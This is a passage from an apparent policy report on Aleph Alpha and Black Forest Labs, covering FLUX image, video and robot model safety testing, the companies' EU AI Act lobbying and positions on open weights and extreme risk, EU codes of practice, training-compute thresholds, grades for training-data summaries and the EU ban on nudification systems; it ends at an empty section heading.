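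The company does not say how many takedown requests it has sent or how many succeeded. A successful request can matter a lot, because a popular adapter on a public site may reach thousands of people who would not know how to make one. But a takedown does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Newer image models

Black Forest Labs has since released several more capable models, and the FLUX.2 results don't necessarily apply to them. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weight model on 15 October 2026, under a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. The model can run with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 13 for the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 models, and accepts up to ten reference pictures. In the company's own tests, it scored 91 Elo points above the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] at generating pictures from text, which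 under the standard Elo formula means people would prefer its picture about 63% of the time.

Move the Needle reports that the company filtered the data for this model, gave it targeted safety training and commissioned Cinder to test both the base version and a faster distilled one. That is the right process, and the company evidently kept it after FLUX.2. But as of early December 2026, no failure rates or comparisons with rivals from those tests appear to be public. Results for the base version would be especially useful, because the company built it for fine-tuning and it supported LoRA training from the first day.

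FLUX 3.1 Image followed on 3 December. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) promotes the model as fast, generating or editing a picture in about three seconds, and precise at editing. A user can brush over part of a photograph and describe what should replace it, without changing the rest. The company's examples include swapping an outfit, and it suggests using the model to let millions of shoppers try on clothes virtually.

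The ability to edit part of a photograph while leaving the rest intact needs its own adversarial testing, because changing an outfit and removing it are nearly the same operation with different prompts. It also makes a fake more convincing by preserving the victim's face and surroundings. Filters should make misuse much harder on the company's hosted service, but the company also lets businesses license FLUX weights, fine-tune them and run them on their own machines, where filtering is up to the customer. As of 5 December, only two days after its release, FLUX 3.1 Image appears to have no public evaluation comparable to the one for FLUX.2.

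### Video, sound and robots

The FLUX 3 family also has capabilities that FLUX.2 lacked. FLUX 3 Video makes clips of up to 20 seconds with sound. It can animate a photograph, move a person from an existing video into a new scene, continue a recording and generate speech in several languages. When Black Forest Labs announced the family in July 2026, it promised an early access phase for each capability, partly for "rigorous safety-testing". As of early December, it does not appear to have published safety test results for video or sound.

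Tests on still pictures are a poor substitute for tests on video. A clip may start with a clothed person and end with that person undressed, so a filter that checks only the first frame would miss it. At 24 frames a second, a 20-second clip has 480 frames, and checking every one takes far more computation than checking a single picture. Some harmful clips would pass even that check because the harm is in the audio, as when a politician at a desk announces that an election has been postponed. Testers would need to find out whether the model can imitate a real person's voice from a short recording, and whether the filters check sound as well as images.

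The company's updated usage policy, released in August, forbids unlawful impersonation by voice as well as by image, and content likely to mislead voters. It requires "verified, documented, and informed consent" for realistic sexual depictions of real people. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026) make developers outside the EU responsible for screening what their users submit, including source videos, and for imposing rules at least as strict as the company's own. Small app developers may struggle to screen video well, so much depends on the quality of Black Forest Labs' own filters.

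FLUX 3 Action raises a different kind of risk, because its output can move a machine. The published evidence so far concerns how well it works. Move the Needle reports that it completed 42.9% of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tests in which a robot handles objects, and ranked second on the leaderboard in October. The score does not distinguish between dropping a cup and hitting someone nearby. A safety test would need to count collisions with people separately and check what the model does when a person walks into the workspace or a camera is blocked.

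Black Forest Labs says that FLUX-mimic, a related model built with the robotics firm mimic, has already been used outside the laboratory, at the carmaker Audi. Factories usually have fences, speed limits and emergency stops that work whatever the model does, so the immediate danger is probably small. Those protections would be harder to provide in a home or a hospital. As of early December 2026, Black Forest Labs does not appear to have published any physical safety tests of its robot models.

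## What have the two companies said about regulation, openness and extreme risk?

In 2023 Aleph Alpha lobbied the German government to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models. Black Forest Labs now makes the related argument that governments should restrict the release of open models only as a last resort. Both companies have accepted more regulation than these positions suggest. They have said almost nothing about extreme risks, such as AI that escapes human control.

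### Aleph Alpha's campaign against rules for models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by use. A program that screened job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. The models behind chatbots didn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can do both jobs. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore backed duties for the companies that develop such models, regardless of how their customers use them.

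Andrulis had objected to these duties a month earlier in written evidence to the digital committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament (*Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*). The draft required developers to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Andrulis asked how a small company could do this without hiring or buying expertise in all these fields. He suspected that rich foreign companies were calling for strict rules because they could afford the lawyers and their smaller rivals could not. He also complained about vague legal terms that the courts might take years to settle, while customers were already raising the future rules in contract negotiations.

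Some of this was fair, because it is hard to say what test would show that a language model is safe for the rule of law. The complaint about cost became weaker six months later, when Aleph Alpha announced its large funding round, even though only €110 million of that was equity. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025) cites a later estimate, from the German AI Association and a venture capital firm, that complying with the Act could cost a startup €200,000 a year. Both organisations had little reason to underestimate the cost. A model developer would probably pay more than an average startup, but Aleph Alpha could have afforded ten times as much.

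Aleph Alpha had only about 60 people but unusually good access to the government. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, it met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, all took part in such meetings. Andrulis also met the whole cabinet at its August retreat in Meseberg. Another campaign group, LobbyControl, obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should cover only applications of AI, not models.

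Some of the meetings may have been about something other than the Act, since the government had its own reasons for wanting to support a German AI company. The freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat published memos from the economics ministry in which officials proposed a round table with large companies and startups, including Aleph Alpha, and advised the ministry to make its own role visible. In another memo on the platform, officials worried that without German models the country would lose talent and have little influence over how models met legal requirements. They named two relative successes, Luminous and Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs' founders had helped create Stable Diffusion.

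(Aleph Alpha's first entry in the German lobby register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), gives the number of staff working on lobbying as 51 to 60. That was nearly the whole company, so somebody probably misread the form.)

### The October compromise

By October the EU's governments were discussing a proposal from Spain, which then chaired their negotiations. It would set basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for "very capable" models, identified by the amount of computation used in training. Aleph Alpha, two other startups and an industry body responded in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They rejected the computing threshold, arguing that it would need constant updating, would be easy to get around and did not correlate with what a model can do.

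The last claim is too strong. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more computation are usually more capable, which is why the largest labs spend so much on chips. But the signatories were right that a fixed threshold would become outdated, and Aleph Alpha's own Kolibri is an example. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the first 20 trillion tokens of its training took about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is 4% of the 10²⁵ at which the final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, yet Kolibri can solve competition mathematics problems that the largest models of 2023 could not.

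The signatories also made a counterproposal that was stricter than the position in Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers. Every developer would document its model, including its risks and training data, and attack it internally to find weaknesses. A developer that published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Any other developer would have to let EU-approved testers attack the model before it went on sale, set up a system for reducing risks, and submit to independent audits afterwards.

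Aleph Alpha's main product, Luminous, was not available to download, so the company was proposing that Luminous undergo outside tests and audits unless it published the model. This was a real concession, but the proposal allowed exceptions for business secrets, which might have let the company count as open while withholding a lot of information.

The proposal's main flaw was its exemption for open models. The rationale for the exemption was that outsiders can inspect a published model themselves, but they can do so only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. If anything, an open model needs more outside testing before release than a closed one.

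### Could a customer repair a faulty model?

In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, attributed the plan to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral and criticized it for including no outside checks or penalties. The German AI Association (2023), an industry group to which Aleph Alpha belongs, supported the three governments and called for the EU AI Act to remain a product safety law.

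The main objection to regulating only uses is that customers can't fix faults in a model they did not build. Suppose a city uses a language model to draft answers to housing applications, and the model has learned from its training data to write less helpful letters to people with Turkish names. The city might notice this through careful testing and could instruct the model to treat everyone equally, but it cannot search the training data for the cause and probably lacks the staff to retrain the model. Every other city using the model would have to discover the same fault separately, whereas the developer could correct it once. Corporate Europe Observatory makes this point when it describes the biases in such systems as "baked into" them.

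Aleph Alpha's later work supports the reply. Few of its customers could have done the safety training that removed most of Pharia-1's unsafe answers, and none would have known how common those answers were if the company had not measured this and published the results.

Andrulis had conceded in his written evidence that developers owe their customers information. He wrote that companies using AI for high-risk purposes need to know about the provider's methods and have some control over where the model runs, and that without this they could hardly be expected to use it responsibly. The disagreement was about whether developers must also look for faults and correct them, and in October Aleph Alpha accepted much of that obligation too.

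Andrulis is still right that many risks depend on the setting, which the customer knows best. That is a good reason to give customers duties of their own, but not to exempt developers from dealing with faults that turn up in every setting.

### After the deal

On 8 December 2023, EU negotiators reached a deal that set transparency rules for all general-purpose models and further duties for those above a computing threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory regards this as a victory for the industry, because the deal dropped most of the Parliament's binding obligations. The victory was incomplete for Aleph Alpha, since the three governments did not get their self-regulation and the threshold that the company had rejected became law. But according to the same group, only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time, so the heavier duties did not affect Aleph Alpha.

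In a press release four days after the deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it, warned again about undefined terms, and promised to implement the rules in an exemplary way. In the following weeks, Andrulis called the Act "not horrible" and said earlier drafts were "much worse", according to Clark (2024) in *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. He still thought the Act might divert founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024).

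When a new German coalition considered reopening the Act in March 2025, Andrulis was less enthusiastic than other founders. The head of the software company Choco told Sifted that the Act "has to go". Andrulis said that plenty of small things could be better, but that changing the law might take a while and create new uncertainty. He said his company needed to expand its business now.

The EU did reopen the Act in November 2025, when the Commission proposed a package called the digital omnibus. As von Eynern and Schnock explain in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, one of the package's main changes was to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, that were due to apply from August 2026. The Parliament and the member states kept the delay but restored a duty to register high-risk systems. The delay concerns the rules on uses of AI, which Aleph Alpha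 had always said it could accept, and it mostly helps the company's customers.

As of early December 2026, neither Aleph Alpha nor Black Forest Labs appears to have published a position on these amendments. Aleph Alpha comes closest in its lobby register entry of 31 July, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), which lists four aims, up from one in January. The company wants a practical German law to implement the AI Act, uniform enforcement across Europe with little bureaucracy, a reading of copyright law that is open to new technology, and a similarly light application of data protection law. The description under data protection repeats the one for the AI Act word for word, so it is unclear what the company wants there.

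Aleph Alpha's lobbying operation is small. The company reported spending between €50,001 and €60,000 on lobbying in 2025 and employing the equivalent of half a full-time employee for it, although both chief executives are among its five registered lobbyists. Technology companies together spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels that year, according to von Eynern and Schnock.

### Black Forest Labs' case for openness

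Black Forest Labs has argued for open models since it began. Its three founders made the case in a16z's *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models* (2024), a podcast released two weeks after the company's launch. Rombach made it again to G7 leaders in June 2026, in a speech the company published as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026).

Black Forest Labs says openness serves competition, innovation and security. On competition, Rombach argued that open models let businesses build their own AI instead of renting it from a handful of companies. This is true of the smaller FLUX models under the Apache licence, but less true of FLUX.2 [dev], which businesses have to pay the company to use in their products.

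On innovation, Rombach pointed out that researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for anyone to use. Chen and Brooks, Black Forest Labs' legal and policy leads, made the same point to a16z, and Brooks added the examples of Linux and Android. The history is accurate, but much of it concerns published research and ordinary software. A developer can publish a paper on how its model works without releasing the weights.

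The security argument for open models is partly that users can inspect them and run them without sending data to another company. Brooks also warned that if the only good open models came from China, they would spread Chinese censorship, for example through image generators that cannot parody Xi Jinping. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 that Black Forest Labs signed, adds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

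That last argument does not carry over well to image models. A company under attack can use a capable model to find and fix security flaws in its software, but someone whose classmates have made a sexual deepfake of her gains nothing from being able to download FLUX. Open image models do help researchers who study misuse, though this is a much weaker kind of defence. The Oxford researchers, for example, could count altered models only because people had shared them publicly.

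Rombach told the G7 leaders that open innovation "poses unique challenges, especially in image, video, and audio", because people can modify a model to make harmful content and its developer will struggle to withdraw it. Black Forest Labs had said much the same in February. Brooks went a little further in the a16z interview, acknowledging that visual AI adds significantly to some risks.

As evidence that the company was meeting these challenges, Rombach cited Cinder's comparison with rival models. He did not mention that the comparison did not cover modified models, although modification was one of the two problems he had just described.

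### Which rules would Black Forest Labs accept?

Rombach supports "targeted regulation" and welcomed new legal measures against sexual deepfakes in the United States, the EU and Britain. Brooks told a16z that governments should first work out where existing law falls short. As an example of a gap, he noted that the United States made non-consensual intimate imagery a federal crime only in 2025. He was also fairly positive about laws requiring developers to disclose their risk assessments and test results.

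Brooks objects to laws that define how much risk is acceptable. He considers it unfair to compare closed developers, who can meet such a limit by adding filters, with open developers, who have to meet it in the weights alone.

But the law probably should not ignore the difference. If two models are equally capable and only one has filters that nobody can switch off, the other will probably cause more harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, proposes that rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, "rather than ideology or commercial pressure", should determine how openly a developer may release a model. Black Forest Labs already does a version of this when it tests a model before deciding whether to release it. The disagreement is about whether anyone outside the company should be able to block a release.

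To address Europe's dependence on foreign AI, the think tank Centre for Future Generations suggests instead that governments buy from European open-weight developers and invest in the safety infrastructure needed to manage powerful models. That would suit both companies and help with a problem Brooks himself raises, that safeguards in the model can never remove all the risk.

### Extreme risk

Andrulis submitted his evidence to the Bundestag in the same month that hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He did not mention extinction, but he predicted that AI would soon carry out complex office work and operate ordinary software. He saw this as a direct danger to the German economy, which depends on skilled workers. He wrote that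 "we" could not stop or slow the development but could shape it to some extent.

That comes close to rejecting the pause that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had called for two months earlier. It is a reasonable judgement about Germany, which could not have stopped OpenAI. But it does not rule out the United States and China slowing AI down together, a possibility he did not discuss.

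In 2023 press releases, Aleph Alpha described its mission as building the foundations for "an era of strong AI", a term that usually means AI with general abilities like a human's. Yet as of early December 2026, none of Andrulis, Weinbach, Spoerri or Scheer appears to have made a public statement about superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. The company came closest in the October 2023 proposal, which acknowledged that very capable models could pose greater risks and would have required closed developers to assess "possible systemic risks".

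Black Forest Labs has also said little about catastrophic risk. The harms Rombach named at the G7 were sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. The company probably came closest to discussing catastrophe in public when Brooks made a dismissive remark about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for catastrophic harm. He called liability for "exotic and fuzzy ill-defined harms" the wrong approach, and preferred SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed a year later.

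SB 1047 listed the harms it covered, which included mass casualties from biological weapons, and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Whether these are "exotic" is a matter of opinion, but "ill-defined" is not a good description of them. The bill was much vaguer about how careful a developer had to be, and Brooks would have had a better case if he had criticised that.

Concentrating on sexual abuse is sensible for a company that makes still images, but it may not be enough for the company Black Forest Labs wants to become. Brooks expects its models to end up inside robots and software agents that act in "really consequential environments", and Rombach told the G7 that visual models would soon be critical infrastructure. When the company joined a group of AI labs convened by Nvidia, Rombach said in favour of open models that they "help drive frontier capabilities", according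 to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. People who worry about extreme risk would consider that a drawback.

Both companies do discuss one large danger, the concentration of power. Andrulis told Bloomberg that the biggest technology companies could dominate AI, and Rombach warned of a world reliant on a few firms. Many people with no commercial interest in the issue share this concern, but it is also the one large risk that gives customers a reason to buy from Aleph Alpha or Black Forest Labs.

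### The letters they signed

Black Forest Labs was among the first 25 signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights, which urges American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Tom's Hardware observed that all the model developers among the 25 already published weights. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A longer list of signatories includes Cohere, SAP and Siemens, but not Aleph Alpha. It also includes Cinder, the firm that Black Forest Labs pays to test its models. That is another reason to want results from a tester without a public position on open weights, though it does not discredit Cinder's results.

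The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Black Forest Labs' own licence for FLUX.2 [dev] forbids using the model to train a commercial one. This is consistent with the letter, because the signatories accept that contracts may limit distillation.

Eight months earlier, Black Forest Labs had signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), along with the German AI Association and many European civil society groups. It has therefore supported openness as a route to both European independence and American leadership. These positions don't contradict each other, and both suit a company with offices in Freiburg and San Francisco.

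There is no clear public record that leaders of either company signed the 2023 pause letter, the 2023 extinction statement, or the 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it. It is also unclear whether either company joined the 2025 appeals by European businesses to delay the AI Act. Some of these letters and statements have tens of thousands of signatures, and not signing is in any case weak evidence of disagreement.

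### Is it all self-interest?

There is no sign that Aleph Alpha ever called for strict duties on model developers, even after its business gave it a reason to in 2024. By then it was selling software that could run on Mistral's models, so such duties would have fallen partly on Mistral and given Aleph Alpha better information about what it was buying. This suggests that its stance did not simply follow its business, though it still trained some models of its own and may not have wanted to reopen an argument it had mostly won.

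Self-interest better explains the changes in tone. Andrulis fought the Act while its content was still undecided, and preferred stability once he had a product to sell under it. The list of lobbying aims grew from one to four in the months before Kolibri's release, and the copyright aim is an obvious concern for a company training a model on trillions of tokens. New management and the planned merger could also explain the longer list.

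People at Black Forest Labs supported openness before the company existed. Rombach, Esser and Blattmann published their research and helped release Stable Diffusion before they had a business of their own to protect. Brooks argued for open technology in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* while he worked for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. His example is weaker evidence of belief in openness than theirs, because his employer then had the same commercial interest in it as Black Forest Labs.

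The company now says more about the dangers of its models than it used to. At its launch in 2024, it promised that wide access to them would increase public trust. By 2026, after the Grok pictures and with a policy team in place, it was describing the dangers to heads of government and asking for some regulation. The rules it favours mostly place little burden on it. Criminal penalties for deepfakes fall on the people who make them, and disclosure laws require tests that it already runs.

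Commercial interest also explains why Black Forest Labs doesn't release all its models openly. In *FLUX.2* (2025), the company describes its approach as "open core", meaning that it gives some models away and sells access to others, such as FLUX.2 [pro], whose weights it doesn't release. It presents this as a way to pay for the open releases, which is reasonable. But if openness made models more secure, that would be a reason to release the weights of [pro] as well.

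## What do the EU codes they signed require of them?

Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have signed the same two EU codes of practice, one on general-purpose AI models and one on marking AI-generated content. Both codes mostly spell out how to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes, so signing them committed the companies to little new. The only part that deals with extreme risk applies to the most powerful models, and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri is far below that level. For Black Forest Labs, the most important new rule comes from the AI Act itself rather than either code. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that readily produce sexual deepfakes or CSAM and lack adequate safeguards.

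### The General-Purpose AI Code

The AI Act states many of its duties for general-purpose models in a sentence or two, which leaves developers unsure what would satisfy a regulator. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to fill in the details, and it was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Other developers have to show compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

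The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter requires developers to fill in a standard form about each model's design, training and intended uses, and to keep it up to date. The form is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model, so the public may never see it.

Under the copyright chapter, a developer adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It promises not to get around paywalls when it collects training data from the web, and to obey the machine-readable signals website owners use to opt out. It also takes steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works, and gives rightsholders a way to complain.

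The safety and security chapter is much more demanding. A developer must write a framework for managing severe risks and apply it before releasing a model. The developer must examine whether the model could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. It must also protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models.

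This chapter covers only models with systemic risk because the Act imposes the matching duties only on their developers. The reasoning is that the most advanced models are the most likely to have dangerous new abilities, and that testing for these is expensive. A small company with an average model would pay a lot to learn that its model lacks abilities that even larger models don't have.

The Act also exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from most of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Kolibri's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify, so Aleph Alpha's 189-page technical report went well beyond the legal minimum. FLUX.2 [dev] should not qualify, because its licence forbids commercial use. Developers of fully open models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

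### Which chapters did each company sign?

Both companies are on the Commission's list of signatories, as are Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Aleph Alpha told the AI Office in July 2025 that it would sign the transparency and copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk. Bertuzzi connects this decision with the company's shift from frontier models to business software, some of it built on other developers' models. The choice was reasonable, since the safety chapter would not have applied to any of Aleph Alpha's models.

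The public list does not show which chapters Black Forest Labs signed. It notes a partial signature only for xAI, which signed just the safety chapter. The lack of a note for Black Forest Labs is poor evidence that it signed all three chapters, because the list has no such note for Aleph Alpha either. Which chapters Black Forest Labs signed would matter in practice only if a FLUX model posed systemic risk.

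Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* gives several reasons for signing. The company liked the emphasis on transparency towards customers who build on a model, the lighter obligations for smaller companies, and an AI Office that would begin by talking to developers. It also expected more legal certainty, which Andrulis had wanted since 2023.

Aleph Alpha adds that "progress does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them". That overstates its own record, since it lobbied hard in 2023 to keep models out of the Act. The claim fits the code better, because the AI Office invited the company to contribute to the drafting. Aleph Alpha takes some credit for getting "security-by-design" into the final version, although the security chapter was the one it had told the AI Office it would not sign.

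### How far is Kolibri from the threshold?

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training reaches 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers usually estimate this number as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

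Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026) gives the token counts for three stages of training. Kolibri uses 3.46 billion parameters per token, so the running total is:

| Stage | Tokens | Total operations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Mid-training | 3.44 trillion | 4.9 × 10²³ |
| Training on long texts | 201 billion | 4.9 × 10²³ |

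Training Kolibri therefore took about a twentieth of the computation at which the presumption starts. The formula leaves out some of the computation for relating tokens to each other in long texts, and the table leaves out the final stage, in which the model was trained on more than 1.2 million tasks. But the omitted computation would have to be about 19 times the table's total to reach that threshold.

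Le Fil IA's article is a machine-written summary of another outlet's report, so a check that doesn't use the token counts is useful. Aleph Alpha used 768 B200 chips for 21 days in the first stage. Each chip can do at most about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in fast, low-precision 8-bit arithmetic. If every chip had run nonstop at that speed, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the top speed.

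Kolibri sends each token to only a few of its experts, which saved Aleph Alpha money and kept the model far below the threshold for the Act's heaviest duties. Training an ordinary model with the same 78.1 billion parameters on the same text would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over that threshold. There is no sign that Aleph Alpha chose the design for legal reasons, and the savings alone are enough to explain the choice.

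The threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can also decide that a model below it poses systemic risk based on its capabilities. That seems unlikely for Kolibri because many stronger open models are available, but this power will matter more as designs become more efficient.

### What is known about FLUX?

It is much harder to tell how much computation was used to train the FLUX models, and the available facts allow only a rough estimate. Developers report the figure on the code's documentation form, which regulators can request, but the public summary of training data has no field for it.

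If Black Forest Labs trained a model of 32 billion parameters, the size of FLUX.2 [dev], on pictures of about one megapixel, the model would process each picture as roughly 4,096 tokens. Training on one picture would then take 6 × 32 billion × 4,096, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ would take nearly 13 billion pictures. The company says the training data for FLUX 3 includes more than a billion images. A model of that size would have to be trained on each of a billion images about 13 times to reach the threshold. Developers usually do much of the training on smaller pictures, which require far fewer operations, so a model trained only on still images could easily stay below it.

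Black Forest Labs also trained FLUX 3 on video and sound, and a clip contains many more tokens than a picture. The company could probably afford to cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a chip costs $3 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (both assumptions), that many operations would cost about $21 million, and the company has raised more than $450 million. If one of its models crossed the threshold, the Act would require the company to notify the Commission, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Its published safety tests have concentrated on sexual imagery, so this would be a big change.

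### Grading the training data summaries

Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they signed the code. The Act includes this duty mainly so that people can enforce their rights, for example when an illustrator suspects that a developer has used her drawings. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement followed a year later, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began, such as Pharia-1 and FLUX.1.

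The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, grades the summaries. Its *Methodology* describes 242 questions about the document and its contents, such as whether the developer names a specific contact or provides a working link. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much a missing answer would matter. The researchers chose the weights and acknowledge that this was subjective.

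The answers produce two grades. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. An A+ requires at least 95% of the available points, a B 75%, a C+ 60% and a C 50%. The lab has found 80 summaries so far and graded most of them. The table gives a selection from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

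| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Command A+ | Cohere | C | C |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

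Aleph Alpha did very well. Only the French developer Pleias matched its transparency grade, though several others did better on usefulness. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got a C+ and a D+, and most of Anthropic's got a C and a D+. Cohere's grades were also well below Aleph Alpha's, so it would be a loss if the combined company adopted Cohere's way of writing summaries.

Black Forest Labs scored 76.16% for transparency, barely enough for a B, and 59.42% for usefulness, just short of a C+. It got full marks for describing public datasets but lost points for saying too little about private datasets from third parties and the general make-up of its training data. The section on data processing, which covers how a developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content, scored only 22% for usefulness. A fuller account there would also help anyone checking the company's filtering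 for CSAM.

The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could not find one, including FLUX.2 [dev], [pro], [max] and Klein. FLUX.2 [dev] came out in November 2025, too late to qualify for the extension to 2027. If the lab is right, Black Forest Labs published a respectable summary for its newest family but none for the models on which it has published the most safety evidence. The list also includes four models from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, but none from Aleph Alpha.

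Some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that developers often put summaries on obscure pages. It also found that developers named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, without saying which version they used. No developer listed the specific websites it collected data from, although the template calls for them.

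These grades measure disclosure, not safety. A developer could train a model on stolen medical records and extremist forums and still get an A+ for describing the data clearly. The lab also assumes that a developer's statements are true unless the document contradicts itself, so it would not catch a false account that is consistent. Kolibri's A+ is good evidence that Aleph Alpha takes documentation seriously, but it is no evidence of whether Kolibri will help someone write malicious software. Likewise, Anthropic's lower grades don't show that its models are more dangerous.

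### The code on marking AI-generated content

The second code deals with deception. Under the AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read, and the code sets out ways to do this. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One section of the code is for providers, and the other is for organisations that use AI systems, who may have to tell the public that a picture is a deepfake.

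By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one section, according to the European Commission. They include Microsoft, Greek news sites and the National Bank of Romania. Aleph Alpha signed the section for providers, and Black Forest Labs signed both.

Black Forest Labs was already attaching provenance records to images from its hosted service, so the new duty probably changed little there. The law places this duty on providers of complete AI systems, such as apps, and a downloadable model is usually only one component of such a system. The Commission still invited model developers to sign the code because they can build in marks that app makers would otherwise have to add. If Black Forest Labs also applies the code to its open models, it will be doing more than the law requires.

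Text is harder to mark than pictures, which is a problem for Aleph Alpha. One method makes the model slightly favour certain tokens, in a pattern that a detector can recognise over several paragraphs. Editing the text weakens the pattern, and a short reply may contain too few tokens to show it. People who download Kolibri can also generate text without the pattern. A mark might not be much use anyway to someone who receives an official letter that a civil servant has checked and rewritten.

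### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The EU added the AI Act's ban on nudification apps in July 2026 as part of the digital omnibus, the package that also delayed the rules for high-risk uses. The ban covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, and those that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 2 December. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

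A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. This is the easy case, and it covers the "undressing" apps that prompted the law. An ordinary image generator can also fall under the ban, but only if it meets both of these conditions in the text that the European Union adopted:

- Its design, training or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
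- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. An online shop whose image generator produces a nude picture by accident does not break the ban.

The regulation does not apply to many legitimate uses, including cartoons, nude pictures of people who can't be identified, and virtual clothes-fitting that leaves intimate parts covered. Black Forest Labs promotes FLUX 3.1 Image for that kind of fitting, so the exception is valuable to the company. The regulation also allows testers to attack a system to check whether it complies. For CSAM, this applies only where national law already gives testers a defence, so the legal obstacle to such tests remains in many countries.

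The ban probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate at home, though criminal law often does. This is because the AI Act does not count someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes as a "deployer", its term for a user with legal duties. The ban puts pressure on companies that supply the tools.

### What the ban means for open weights

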